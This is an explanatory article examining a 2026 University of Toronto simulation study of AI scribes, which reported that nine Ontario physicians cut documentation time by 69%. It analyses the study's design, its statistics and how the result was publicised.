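# The Toronto simulation study that found AI scribes cut physicians' documentation time by 69%

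## AI scribes and the Ontario project behind the study

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the medical note from it. Nine primary care physicians in Ontario spent 36.3% of a simulated visit on documentation when they wrote the note themselves, and 11.2% when they used an AI scribe. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports the difference as a 69.1% cut in documentation time.

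LaShawn Murray, the lead author, is a PhD student in mechanical and industrial engineering at the University of Toronto. The simulated visits took place at Women's College Hospital in Toronto. Documentation time in this study means the time a physician spent typing, handwriting and pasting the note, so it excludes referrals, billing and prescriptions. The simulation was part of a larger project that the Ontario government funded in the hope of reducing the hours family doctors spend on administration.

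### The visit note and the time it takes

A visit note is the written account of one encounter. The next clinician to see the patient relies on it. Notes are also used for billing, research, insurance claims, legal proceedings and coroners' investigations, according to the *Advice to the Profession* on medical records from the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO), the province's medical regulator. The CPSO requires doctors to write the note as soon as possible after the visit, because a record becomes less reliable the longer the doctor waits.

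The note usually goes into an electronic medical record (EMR), the software that holds a patient's history, diagnoses, medications, allergies and test results. American studies mostly call it an electronic health record.

Many doctors write their notes in the SOAP (Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan) format, which the CPSO describes as one of the most widely recommended. For a patient with heartburn, the Subjective section covers what the patient reports, such as burning after meals for three weeks, and relevant symptoms the patient denies, such as trouble swallowing. The Objective section contains what the doctor measures or finds on examination. The Assessment section gives the diagnosis or possible diagnoses, and the Plan section lists the drug and dose, any tests, the advice given and the follow-up. The patient and doctor say much of this aloud during the visit, but a doctor may,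 for example, press on the patient's abdomen, find nothing wrong and not mention it.

It is hard to say how many hours this takes because the best-known figures count different work. Documents from the Ontario project cite 19 hours of administration a week, a figure from the Ontario College of Family Physicians' *A Profession in Crisis* (2023). The 1,343 family doctors surveyed reported working 47.7 hours a week on average, including 19.1 on administrative tasks. About 12 of those hours went to the inbox and patient-related administration, 4 to things like sick notes and insurance forms, and 3 to running the practice. None of these categories covers visit notes alone, so a scribe can affect only some unknown part of the 19 hours.

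A later survey of 1,924 physicians, including specialists, by the Canadian Medical Association and the Canadian Federation of Independent Business (CFIB) found a much lower total, a national average of 9.1 hours of paperwork a week, according to Doctors of BC, the British Columbia physicians' association. *Sask. doctors losing more than 10 hours a week to paperwork* (paNOW, 2026) gives the Ontario figure as about 10.7 hours. The total is probably lower partly because the survey included specialists, who had less paperwork than family doctors. *Red tape steals a month of doctors' time every year* (CFIB, 2026) reports that 28% of physicians in the same survey already used an AI scribe.

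Software logs give a closer measure of the time spent on visit notes. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports that American outpatient physicians spent 5.8 hours active in the EMR for every 8 hours of scheduled patient time, including 2.3 hours on documentation. Primary care physicians spent 7.3 hours in the EMR. Observers who watched primary care clinicians at the US Veterans Health Administration found that EMR work took up 35% of an in-person visit, according to *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*. That is close to the 36.3% in Toronto, though the American figure includes reading the chart as well as writing in it.

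### How an AI scribe works

An AI scribe is software that picks out what belongs in a doctor's note from the doctor's conversation with the patient. The dictation software that doctors have had for years types a note that the doctor composes aloud.

In *AI Scribes* (2023, revised December 2025), the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal disputes, advises physicians to obtain consent before recording. They should explain the recording's purpose and the risks to privacy and accuracy in understandable language, then document that discussion in the chart.

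*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the next step, recording. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop converts sound in the room into an electrical signal. The device measures that signal thousands of times a second and stores each measurement as a number. All later steps work from these numbers, so a rash that the doctor examines without describing it aloud never enters the system. The data often leave the clinic. In one American pediatric study, *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe*, clinicians recorded visits on their own phones, which sent encrypted audio to cloud servers in the United States.

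Speech recognition software then turns the audio into a transcript. More than one string of words may fit fast, accented or overlapping speech, so the software picks probable wording based on the sound and its training data. It may also have to identify who is speaking. Kuhn points out that if it gets this wrong, a clinician's question can end up in the record as a statement by the patient.

A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, drafts the note from the transcript. It also receives instructions about the format, such as to use the four SOAP parts. Kuhn's main caution about this stage is that these models write fluently whether or not the content is right, and people tend to check a note less carefully when it reads well.

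Most of the products in the Ontario project had an older design than the 2026 scribes described above, according to *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025). These products paired speech recognition with language-processing models tuned for clinical documentation, whereas a newer scribe might use a general-purpose large language model like those behind ChatGPT. Even so, five of the six products that Ha and colleagues tested drafted a SOAP note from a 15-minute recorded visit in under a minute, and the slowest took 1 minute 40 seconds.

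The clinician then reads the draft and corrects it. Physicians in Ontario are obliged to do this. In its *Advice to the Profession* on artificial intelligence, last updated in August 2025, CPSO holds physicians accountable for documentation they produce with a scribe and expects them to check it for accuracy and completeness. The CMPA warns that vendors' terms of use often put the same responsibility on the doctor.

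Last, the note has to get into the EMR. Some scribes connect to it directly, but with four of the six products in the Ontario comparison, users had to switch between two windows and copy and paste the text.

### The Ontario project

The Ontario Ministry of Health asked OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association that helps practices adopt digital tools, to find out whether AI scribes could cut paperwork in primary care. The ministry funded OntarioMD through its agency Ontario Health. OntarioMD commissioned the evaluation from the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation, a research group at Women's College Hospital. The group published its findings in *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* (2024). The eHealth Centre of Excellence, a not-for-profit, helped choose the participating clinicians.

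The hospital's core team included Murray, Emily Ha, Enid Montague (a professor of industrial engineering at the University of Toronto), and the physicians Payal Agarwal and Onil Bhattacharyya. Bhattacharyya directs the hospital institute that houses the centre. All five co-wrote the 2026 article. OntarioMD had a stake in the results, since it promotes digital tools to doctors and now helps clinics adopt scribes, but the hospital team designed and made the measurements.

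The work on scribes had three main parts:

- **A comparison of six products.** Researchers played recordings of four standardized visits to each scribe and rated the transcripts and notes. Three of the products went forward to the simulation.
- **A simulation with nine physicians.** In a mock clinic room at the hospital, the physicians saw standardized patients, people who play a patient from a fixed script, and the team timed their documentation from video. The 69.1% figure comes from here.
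- **A field trial of three products.** Family physicians and nurse practitioners used a scribe with their own patients from 18 March to 5 July 2024.

In February 2024, OntarioMD invited every primary care provider in Ontario to join the field trial. Nearly 1,000 expressed interest. The organizers picked more than 150 to match the province's mix of provider types, practice settings, years of experience and patient populations, and randomly assigned each to one of the three products. Of the 162 who enrolled, the evaluation report covers 152 and their 17,415 visits. The trial had no comparison group because every participant received a scribe. Its findings on time rely on clinicians' own reports in before-and-after surveys.

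The project also included an experiment with a bot that reads finished notes and reminds patients to book follow-up appointments. Thirty clinicians were interested, four had it fully running by the end, and it sent nine messages.

Murray wanted evidence from Ontario. When research on AI scribes first appeared, "we were seeing them come from these large U.S.-based hospital systems", Murray says in the university's news story, *U of T research finds AI scribes save doctors' time* (Younan, 2026). The evaluation team also found mostly American work in its own literature search, where 43 of 51 items on scribes and related automation in primary care came from the United States and 3 from Canada. Younan adds that Ontario physicians work under different privacy rules from American ones, which could affect how scribes fit into a clinic.

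The Ontario rules come mainly from the Personal Health Information Protection Act. Vendors in the project had to store and process data in Canada or properly notify clinicians if they did not, and they had to accept limits on their use of patient information. In January 2026 the province's privacy commissioner issued guidance on scribes, which the law firm BLG (2026) summarizes. Clinics do not normally need patients' consent for the technology they use to process health information, but the commissioner generally expects them to get it for AI scribes. Patients should understand that AI will record the visit, what information it collects, that outside vendors are involved, and the main risks and benefits. Kuhn notes that legal requirements for recording a conversation in the United States vary by jurisdiction.

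These differences are a good reason to test scribes in Ontario clinics, but they matter less for the simulation's finding of a 69% cut in documentation time. Privacy law affects which products a clinic can buy and what a doctor must explain before recording, but it has little obvious effect on how long the doctor spends typing.

### Two years from result to headline

The study reported in the news in September 2026 used data from 2024. The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation had already included the simulation in a report dated 31 July 2024. In that report, nine physicians spent an average of 328.6 seconds per visit on documentation without a scribe and 100.3 seconds with one, a cut of 69.5%. The journal article gives 328.6 and 100.4 seconds, but its headline figure is slightly lower because it compares the share of the visit spent on documentation instead of the number of seconds.

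On 11 September 2024 the sponsor announced, in OntarioMD's *AI scribes show promising results in helping family doctors and nurse practitioners* (2024), that family doctors reported spending "70% to 90% less time on paperwork". This wording is less precise than the laboratory result, which covered only visit notes and came from video timing of staged visits. By August 2025 the CPSO was telling Ontario physicians, in its advice on artificial intelligence, that scribes had led to a 70% reduction in time spent on paperwork. OntarioMD repeats the figure on its *AI scribes* web page, alongside details of the Ontario AI Scribe Program, through which clinics can now buy from approved vendors at a discount.

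Ha and colleagues published the six-product comparison in July 2025. The simulation article appeared in the journal *JAMIA Open* on 7 July 2026, and Younan's story appeared on the engineering faculty's site on 2 September. Three weeks later, the University of Toronto published a second version, *AI scribes could reduce physicians' administrative burden, help ease burnout* (2026), on its main news page. Readers who saw the 69.1% figure that month could easily have mistaken it for a new measurement of current software.

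Because the data are from 2024, the study could overstate or understate the time that current scribes save. Drafting models have improved since then, and better drafts should need less correction. Murray and colleagues also point out that very few scribes connected to Ontario's common EMRs at the time. None of the three in the simulation did, although the physicians spent almost no time copying and pasting.

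## How the simulation was run

Each of the nine physicians came to Women's College Hospital for one 90-minute session and saw four standardized patients. They wrote the note themselves for two patients (the manual visits) and used an AI scribe for the other two, for a total of 18 visits of each kind across the study. The four visits took about an hour in total. A usability survey and an interview filled the rest of the session, but Murray and colleagues do not report the results of either in the 2026 article.

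### The room, the test record and the patients

The team ran the simulation in the hospital's Virtual Care Lab, a space for trying out digital health tools. Women's College Hospital (2021) announced the lab's funding three years before the study. For the simulation, they furnished a room in the lab like a family practice, with an examination bed, a seating area and a laptop at a workstation.

Four cameras filmed each visit. One on the ceiling showed the whole room, one pointed at the keyboard, one on a tripod gave a close view of the physician and patient, and the laptop's built-in camera faced the physician. Microsoft Teams recorded the screen. Researchers synchronized these recordings into a single video, so a viewer could see at any moment whether the physician was typing and what was on the screen.

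The laptop ran a test version of OSCAR Pro, a web-based EMR that many Ontario practices use. Some physicians already knew it, and the others managed with a demonstration and a little help. Each patient's chart was almost empty because the team asked physicians to treat every visit as a new patient's intake appointment.

Members of the evaluation team played the patients. They worked with family doctors to adapt four cases from the website of the College of Family Physicians of Canada, which runs the certification examination in family medicine. Kennedy Jones has wrist pain after a diagnosis of osteoporosis. Bill Snook has acid reflux and a gambling addiction. Helen Pereira has severe anxiety, sleeps badly and insists on getting a drug she has taken before. John Doe had a heart attack three months ago and also has high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The team classed two cases as simple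 and two as complex, but the article does not say which.

A patient like this may have a lot to tell, as the examination material shows. In the College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Overview of Simulated Office Oral (SOO) Structure and Marking* (2023), Bill Snook is a 42-year-old brewery worker who has had burning chest pain for a year and eats antacids all day at work. His last doctor dropped him for missing appointments. He can lose $2,000 a month on slot machines, and the daughter he has never met has just invited him to her graduation. The doctor has to ask to learn most of this, then decide how much of it belongs in the note. The team seems to have altered some cases considerably. In a sample case from the College of Family Physicians of Canada (2023), Helen Pereira has headaches and caregiver burnout.

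### The four visits

Physicians started with a list of the day's patients that gave each one's name, date of birth, reason for visit and appointment time. They then saw the patients in the same fixed order.

| Visit | Case | Who drafted the note | Scribe in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | Physician | Scribe A, running in the background |
| 2 | Simple | Scribe A | Scribe A |
| 3 | Complex | Physician | Scribe B, running in the background |
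| 4 | Complex | Scribe B | Scribe B |

In the manual visits, physicians typed a SOAP note into OSCAR Pro, either while talking to the patient or afterwards, as they would in their own practice. A scribe recorded these visits too, but the physicians did not use it for their notes. The article gives no reason, but one likely purpose was to get a scribe's draft and a physician's note of the same conversation, since the team plans to report on note quality separately.

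In the scribe visits, the software recorded the conversation, and physicians then reviewed the draft and pasted it into OSCAR Pro. They made any changes they thought necessary, some in the scribe's window and some after pasting. They could also take notes on paper. Murray told Younan that physicians began using scratch pads in these visits to help them remember follow-up questions. Typing the chart during a visit had prompted them to think about the case, and Murray calls this the most interesting finding. The habit cannot have been widespread, though, because handwriting averaged less than two seconds per scribe visit.

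A visit ended when the physician saved the note in the EMR. Physicians had to do this in the room before the next patient came in.

### The physicians and their experience with scribes

Four members of the evaluation team recruited the nine physicians by email. They found the first four among people they could easily reach through OntarioMD, the health ministry and their own networks. They recruited the other five after the field trial's participants had agreed to be contacted about the simulation, and chose these five to cover a range of practice types and patient populations.

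Five of the nine doctors had practised for more than ten years, two for five to ten years and two for less than five. Three worked in hospitals or academic settings, one worked alone, and the rest worked in groups or teams. Six said that a significant share of their patients came from historically underserved groups, and three of those six provided care mainly in a language other than English. The group was fairly varied for its size, but nine people cannot represent Ontario's family doctors. The article's limitations section does not mention the small sample.

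All nine were also volunteers. In its 2024 report on the wider project, the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation warns that people who joined were already looking for ways to reduce their paperwork and more open to tools like scribes. About half of the field trial's participants called themselves expert EMR users. Enthusiasm probably increases the time saved, though skill with the EMR may reduce it because a fast typist has less time to save.

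The two accounts of the study differ on how familiar the physicians were with scribes. Murray and colleagues report that six of the nine had used one before. The Centre's report, written by many of the same people, argues that the simulation probably underestimated the benefit because most of the physicians were new users still adjusting to the technology.

Both statements could be true if "prior experience" meant a few weeks of use. The field trial began only in March 2024, so a physician who first tried a scribe there had at most a few months' practice. But neither document states how long anyone had used a scribe, and the argument for an underestimate depends on that.

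Some evidence suggests that experience matters. Rotenstein, a co-author of a large American study of scribe adoption, told TechTarget that the more people use a scribe, the more they benefit. This may be partly because doctors who find a scribe helpful use it more. If six of the nine had already learned to work with a scribe, the simulation's result is closer to the saving for an established user, and there is less reason to adjust it upwards.

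### The three scribes

Each physician used two of the three products. One product was a browser extension and the other two were ordinary browser applications. None connected to OSCAR Pro. The vendors supplied premium accounts and training material, and the team set every scribe to produce a SOAP note.

The team also entered the appointments in advance for the two browser applications, as a clinic normally would. This spared the physicians some setup, which does not count as documentation time.

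### Timing the work from video

Members of the team watched the recordings in Noldus Observer XT, a program for marking when a behaviour starts and stops. They separately coded typing during the visit, typing after it, scrolling, handwriting, pasting the scribe's note, and the time the scribe took to generate its draft. They also marked the start and end of each encounter.

Each coder trained on four encounters, and two people coded every visit so that the team could check them against each other. The software compared the two timelines to see whether the same codes overlapped. The team measured the match with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

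κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of observations on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each mark half the seconds in a video as typing. If they marked them at random, they would agree on about half the seconds, so p_e is 0.5. If they actually agree on 95% of the seconds, kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.90. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

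The team required a kappa of at least 0.90 and 90% raw agreement. When two coders fell short on kappa, the group reviewed the video together using the written definitions. This strict standard makes coding errors an unlikely explanation for a difference of several minutes.

Coders who agree with each other can still share a bias. The coders belonged to the team running the study and could see on the video whether the physician was using a scribe. This probably had little effect on how they coded typing, which needs little interpretation. The people playing the patients were also team members and may have known which visits used a scribe. A patient who volunteers more or rambles changes how much there is to write down, and the article describes no safeguard against this.

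### How the design may have affected the result

Most of the design choices with predictable effects favour the scribe. The order of the visits is the most serious problem, although part of its effect could either favour or disadvantage the scribe.

The manual visit came first in both pairs, so before each scribe visit, physicians had just completed a visit in the same room, with the same EMR (OSCAR Pro) and a case of similar difficulty. Anyone new to OSCAR Pro would have been slowest in visit 1, which was manual. Practice probably makes the scribe look somewhat better than it is. Fatigue may have had the opposite effect, since the last visit, possibly the most tiring, used a scribe.

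Practice probably does not explain most of the saving of nearly four minutes per visit. These physicians already write notes routinely, so they are unlikely to have become that much faster from one patient to the next.

The fixed order of patients is a separate problem. Every physician saw the first patient without a scribe and the second with one, so any difference between the two cases becomes part of the scribe's measured effect. Matching the cases by complexity reduces this problem, but two simple cases can still need notes of quite different lengths. A patient with reflux and a gambling addiction may take longer to write up than one with a sore wrist. The study could overstate the time saved if physicians saw Bill Snook without a scribe, or understate it if they saw him with one. The article does not say which patient appeared in which visit.

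The protocol also had each physician use one scribe for the simple pair and another for the complex pair, so a difference between pairs could come from the software or from the cases.

The usual remedy is to vary the order. Some physicians would document patient 1's visit manually and patient 2's with a scribe, and the others would do the reverse, with about half of each group starting with the scribe. This would have required no extra visits. Murray and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem when they write that the savings may be due to other factors within each encounter or to the specific scribe, but they do not list practice or the fixed order as limitations.

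The researchers acknowledge that the physicians had no text shortcuts in the simulation. Many EMRs let a doctor type a short code that expands into a stock passage, such as the findings of a normal chest examination. Without these codes, the physicians had to type out passages that some of them might normally insert with a few keystrokes. This slowed the manual visits and exaggerated the time saved, though nobody knows by how much, because the researchers did not know how heavily the nine physicians relied on shortcuts in their own practices.

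Treating every patient as new probably also exaggerates the minutes saved, because a new patient needs a full history, whereas the note for a familiar patient's blood pressure check can be a few lines. The effect on the percentage is less clear. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports on a Singapore study in which observers timed clinicians, also nine of them, in real outpatient consultations. The scribe's effects were consistent across new and follow-up patients. This is somewhat reassuring, but a study of 169 consultations could easily miss a moderate difference. Murray and colleagues do not discuss the new-patient rule as a limitation, though they caution generally that the cases may not represent everything seen in primary care.

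The College of Family Physicians of Canada wrote the case scripts to test how doctors interview patients, so most of what belongs in the note comes up in conversation, where a scribe can record it. Clinicians in the Ontario field trial complained that scribes missed physical examinations the doctor didn't describe aloud and had trouble when interpreters or relatives were in the room. Visits that centre on a physical examination or involve three people talking would probably show a smaller time saving.

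The rule that physicians finish each note before seeing the next patient is harder to judge. In a real clinic, doctors often leave notes until the evening. Murray told Younan that late notes take more mental effort because the physician has to remember appointments from days before. The simulation removed that delay, so the manual notes may have been quicker to write than they would be in practice. In this respect, the study could understate how much time a scribe saves a doctor who is usually behind on notes. The authors acknowledge the rule and call for research on after-hours work.

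Last, the team told physicians to use the scribe in every visit assigned to it. Doctors who can choose use it less consistently. The 152 clinicians in the field trial recorded an average of about 115 visits each over roughly three and a half months, or seven or eight a week. The simulation therefore measures the time saved in a visit where the doctor uses the scribe, and the time saved over a working week depends on how often the doctor uses it.

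### Advantages of a simulation

A simulation gives researchers more control than a clinic. In a clinic, a doctor's patients on a day with the scribe may be sicker or more talkative than those on another day, and such differences take many visits to even out. In the simulation, all nine physicians saw the same four cases, so differences between physicians came mostly from how they worked. This removed much of the variation found in an ordinary clinic, though the control would have been more valuable if the order of visits had varied.

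The video also captured work that other methods miss. Tan points out that most real-world studies rely on time stamps in the EMR, which may not reflect actual documentation time. The Toronto physicians sometimes corrected the draft in the scribe's window before pasting it, and the EMR's log would not normally record that typing or notes on a scratch pad. Surveys cover everything but depend on memory.

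The other advantage of simulation is safety. If a scribe invented a symptom or left out an allergy, the mistake went into a fictional patient's test record. The team could also put four cameras in the room without filming anyone's real medical problems. These are good reasons to run a simulation before a wider rollout, although the field trial was under way while the team was still recruiting.

### The age of the software

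The scribes were versions from 2024 or earlier. Both the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation and Ha and colleagues caution that such results describe products at one point in time, because vendors keep retraining their models and adding features.

Current software would probably save more time in the same test, because nearly all the remaining documentation time in the scribe visits was spent typing after the conversation, which better drafts should reduce. Longer drafts could take more time to read, but reading does not count as documentation time in this study.

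Nobody outside the team can check this for the original products, because neither article names them. A new study with current scribes would be fairly easy to set up, because the cases come from public examination material and Murray and colleagues published their coding scheme with the article.

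## What the 69.1% figure counts

The 69.1% reduction covers only time spent typing, handwriting and pasting. Murray and colleagues also timed scrolling, the wait while the software wrote the draft, and post-conversation time, from the end of the talk with the patient until the physician saved the note. The averages per visit, in seconds, were as follows.

| Measure | Without a scribe | With a scribe | p-value in the article |
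|---|---|---|---|
| Typing during the visit | 194.0 | none | not given |
| Typing after the visit | 134.6 | 98.6 | .29 |
| Handwriting | none | 1.7 | not given |
| Documentation time | 328.6 | 100.4 | below .001 |
| Scrolling | 10.2 | 40.3 | below .001 |
| Waiting for the draft | none | 28.7 | not given |
| Post-conversation time | 155.2 | 209.3 | .06 |
| Total encounter time | 922.8 | 861.0 | .44 |

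The time spent pasting rounds to zero. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the scribe had no effect. The team treated values below .05 as statistically significant.

Documentation time fell from about five and a half minutes to just over one and a half in a visit of roughly 15 minutes.

### From seconds to a percentage

For the headline figure, the team converted documentation time into a percentage of each physician's average visit, then averaged across physicians:

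(36.3 − 11.2) / 36.3 = 69.1%

The 69.5% in the 2024 report from the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation comes from the seconds:

(328.6 − 100.3) / 328.6 = 69.5%

The article's figure of 100.4 seconds would give a 69.4% cut, and the difference is only rounding. Comparing shares of visit time gives a slightly smaller cut because visits with the scribe were a little shorter, so each second of typing took up more of the visit.

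Both percentages describe documentation alone. Measured against the whole visit, documentation fell by 25 percentage points.

### Where the typing went

Without a scribe, physicians did 59% of their typing during the conversation and 41% after it, but habits varied a lot. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual visits spread around the average, was over 100 seconds both for typing during the conversation and for typing after it, but only 90.5 seconds for the two combined. Visits with more typing during the conversation must therefore have tended to have less afterwards.

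Physicians using a scribe did not type during the conversation, which accounts for 194 of the 228 seconds saved, or 85%. This is partly because their instructions were to use the scribe and review its draft after the visit, so they had little reason to type while the patient was talking.

Still, the instructions affected when physicians typed more than how much they typed. After the conversation, physicians using the AI scribe typed for 98.6 seconds. In the manual visits they typed for 134.6 seconds, even though they had already done more than half of their typing by then. The drafts therefore replaced a large part of the work, since with a useless draft physicians would have had to type the whole note at that point.

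They also left some of it. A physician who types 40 words a minute would add or replace about 65 words in 98.6 seconds.

### Waiting, reading and editing

In the manual visits, physicians typed for all but about 21 of the 155 seconds after the conversation. With a scribe, the time they spent not typing after the conversation rose to about 111 seconds. Waiting for the draft took 29 of those seconds and scrolling took up to 40. The rest probably went to reading without scrolling and deciding what to change. Murray and colleagues also suggest that reviewing and editing the draft could explain the longer time after the conversation.

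A doctor who wants to know how much time a note takes would probably count at least some of this. The cut depends heavily on what goes into the total:

| What counts as documentation | Without a scribe (seconds) | With a scribe (seconds) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, handwriting and pasting | 328.6 | 100.4 | 69% |
| The same, plus scrolling and waiting for the draft | 338.8 | 169.4 | 50% |
| Typing during the visit, plus everything after the conversation | 349.2 | 209.3 | 40% |
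| The whole visit | 922.8 | 861.0 | 7% |

Only the first row uses the team's own measure of documentation. The 50% and 40% figures come from adding up the article's published averages and do not appear in the article itself.

The 50% figure is uncertain because the coded behaviours may overlap. For example, a physician can scroll through the chart while the software prepares the draft. If the coders marked both at once, adding them counts the same seconds twice, and the real cut is larger than 50%. The 40% figure mostly avoids this problem because it combines typing during the conversation with a single continuous stretch of time after it.

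Of the four figures, 40% is probably the closest to the saving a doctor would notice when producing a note. It may be slightly too low for a clinic where the doctor can do something useful, such as ordering a test, during the half-minute wait.

The Singapore study by Tan used an even broader definition. Observers counted all the time a clinician spent interacting with the computer before, during and immediately after the consultation. In scribe sessions, this included waiting for the draft, reviewing it, editing it and transferring it to the EMR. The average fell 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes.

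The definition explains part of the gap between 15% and 69%. Time at the computer includes tasks that a scribe cannot shorten, such as looking up test results, which lowers the percentage saved. But even the 40% figure from Toronto is well above 15%, so other differences must matter too. The Singapore clinicians were mostly hospital specialists seeing their own patients, some may have used text shortcuts in the comparison sessions, and two-thirds of the consultations were follow-ups. Unfamiliarity with the scribe is an unlikely reason for the smaller saving, because each clinician had generated at least 30 notes with it in the three months before the study.

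### Shorter conversations, similar visits

Subtracting post-conversation time from total encounter time leaves an average of 768 seconds of conversation without a scribe and 652 seconds with one, a difference of almost two minutes. Physicians using a scribe then spent 54 seconds longer finishing the note, so the whole visit was 62 seconds shorter.

The conversation shortened by less than the 194 seconds of typing removed from it, probably because physicians had done some of that typing while the patient was talking. Differences between the cases may also have contributed, since every physician saw the patients in the same order.

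The visits varied so much that the 62-second difference can't be distinguished from no change. A rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 3 minutes 43 seconds shorter to 1 minute 39 seconds longer. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, warns that a small study can miss even a large effect and advises looking at the interval. Here the interval includes both a saving that would be useful to a busy clinic and a modest loss.

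Tan found a similar pattern in real clinics. Consultations averaged 11.5 minutes without the scribe and 10.9 with it, and the total time per patient went from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A scribe could still improve a visit without shortening it. *PhenoPad*, a paper on note-taking software, includes a survey of 66 Ontario clinicians, 76% of whom typed directly into the EMR during visits. Thirty-two percent said their way of taking notes impaired their interactions with patients sometimes to very often. A doctor who is not typing can look at the patient and may notice wincing or quick breathing.

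Observers in the Singapore study found that clinicians looked at the patient for 69.6% of the consultation without the scribe and 77.1% with it. Eye contact increased for eight of the nine clinicians. In a separate survey of 39 patients whose doctors had used the scribe, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. There was no survey of patients seen without the scribe, so the eye-contact figures are the better evidence.

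Younan reports that physicians in the Toronto simulation had fewer interruptions when they used a scribe, which fits the study's finding that they stopped typing in front of the patient. It is reasonable to expect that they also paid the patient more attention, but the article does not measure this. One of the four cameras filmed the physician and patient close up, but the published results do not include eye contact.

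### Could the result be chance?

The team compared the two kinds of visit with an independent-samples t-test. This divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is the average, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of visits of each kind. For total encounter time, the standard deviations were 250.1 and 225.1 seconds. With 18 visits of each kind, t is 61.8 / 79.3, or 0.78, which is small enough to occur often when there is no real difference.

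The article describes the test as one-sided. *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* explains that a one-sided hypothesis predicts the direction of a difference, whereas a two-sided one allows for either direction. Researchers should state in advance which they are using. The choice matters because a one-sided test halves the p-value when the result is in the predicted direction.

The printed p-values look two-sided. Recalculating them from the published averages and standard deviations, with 18 visits of each kind, gives the following:

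| Measure | Printed in the article | Recalculated, two-sided | Recalculated, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing after the visit, as a share of the visit | .29 | .28 | .14 |
| Post-conversation time, as a share of the visit | .06 | .05 | .03 |
| Total encounter time | .44 | .44 | .22 |

Rounding in the published averages can account for the small mismatches in the two-sided column. The team most likely ran two-sided tests and described them wrongly.

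The slip affects how to read the result for post-conversation time, which rose from 16.2% to 23.2% of the visit. The rise would be statistically significant at the .05 level in a one-sided test for an increase, but a test for a decrease would give a p-value of about .97. The increase is less clear when measured in seconds, with a two-sided p-value of about .17, partly because scribe visits were shorter, which inflates the share. The evidence that scribes lengthened this part of the visit is suggestive at best.

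The other problem is that the test treats all 36 visits as independent, although only nine physicians took part and a fast typist is fast in every visit. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, explains that measuring one person's height ten times gives only one independent piece of information about a population, while measuring ten people gives ten. When the same subjects appear in two conditions, the usual remedy is a paired test, which uses the change within each subject.

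Ignoring the pairing can distort the result in either direction, as *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) showed with simulated data. If subjects differ only in their starting points, a test that ignores those differences loses power and may miss a real effect. If the effect itself varies from subject to subject, the test gives too many false positives. In the simulations, the false positive rate reached roughly 20% to 50%, instead of the intended 5%.

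The Singapore results illustrate both possibilities. A simple t-test on documentation time gave a p-value of .07, while Tan's model, which allowed each clinician a different starting point, gave .04. But the model assumed the same effect for everyone, and documentation time fell by 8% to 35% for seven of the nine clinicians and did not fall for the other two. By the reasoning of Aarts and colleagues, the .04 may therefore be somewhat too low.

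The drop in documentation time in Toronto is large enough to remain statistically significant despite these objections. The article's own approach gives a t of about 12. A much stricter test treats each physician's two visits with a scribe as one observation and the two without as another, which leaves nine pairs. It also assumes that the physicians who documented most without a scribe documented least with one, which makes the changes vary as much as possible between physicians. This test still gives a t of about 5.8 and a p-value below .001.

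A paired analysis could change the less certain results, such as total encounter time and post-conversation time. It would require figures for individual physicians, which Murray and colleagues do not publish but offer to share on reasonable request. Reanalysis would not fix the fixed order of visits or the missing text shortcuts, which could still account for part of the drop.

### Writing the note as a way of thinking

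Typing a note may help doctors think as well as record what they already thought, so cutting it could reduce that thinking. Murray told Younan that charting prompted clinical questions, and physicians reportedly took up scratch pads when the scribe did the writing.

Physicians wrote by hand for an average of 1.7 seconds per scribe visit, with a standard deviation of 7.3 seconds. With 18 visits, a standard deviation that large compared with the average is possible only if nearly all the measured handwriting happened in one visit. One visit with about 31 seconds of writing and 17 with none would produce almost exactly these figures. Several physicians may have kept a pad nearby and written a word or two that the coders missed. The article does not discuss scratch pads as a finding.

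Other doctors have made the same observation about prompting. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area between September and November 2024, after watching five of them at work and having the other twelve demonstrate how they used a scribe. One physician said that while typing they used to notice when a note looked too short, and would then ask themselves which group of questions they had forgotten. With a scribe, they lost that check and might not notice a gap until the patient had left.

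Five of the 17 also said they remembered patients less well. The physician who had used short notes as a warning could once reread an old note and recall the visit within 15 seconds, but could not do this with the scribe's notes. The physician suspected the reason was not having written them, though the way scribes lay out a note might also explain it.

Clinicians in England raised similar concerns in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in general practices and hospital clinics. A hospital clinician described dictating a letter as "the process of thinking about the facts". A few users found that the software's summaries did not help them recall the consultation as their own notes did. One general practitioner said it took five minutes to read what had happened at the last visit, compared with 20 seconds for the doctor's own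 brief notes. If that is common, doctors would spend some of the time saved in one visit on reading in the next. The Toronto simulation could not detect this because no patient returned.

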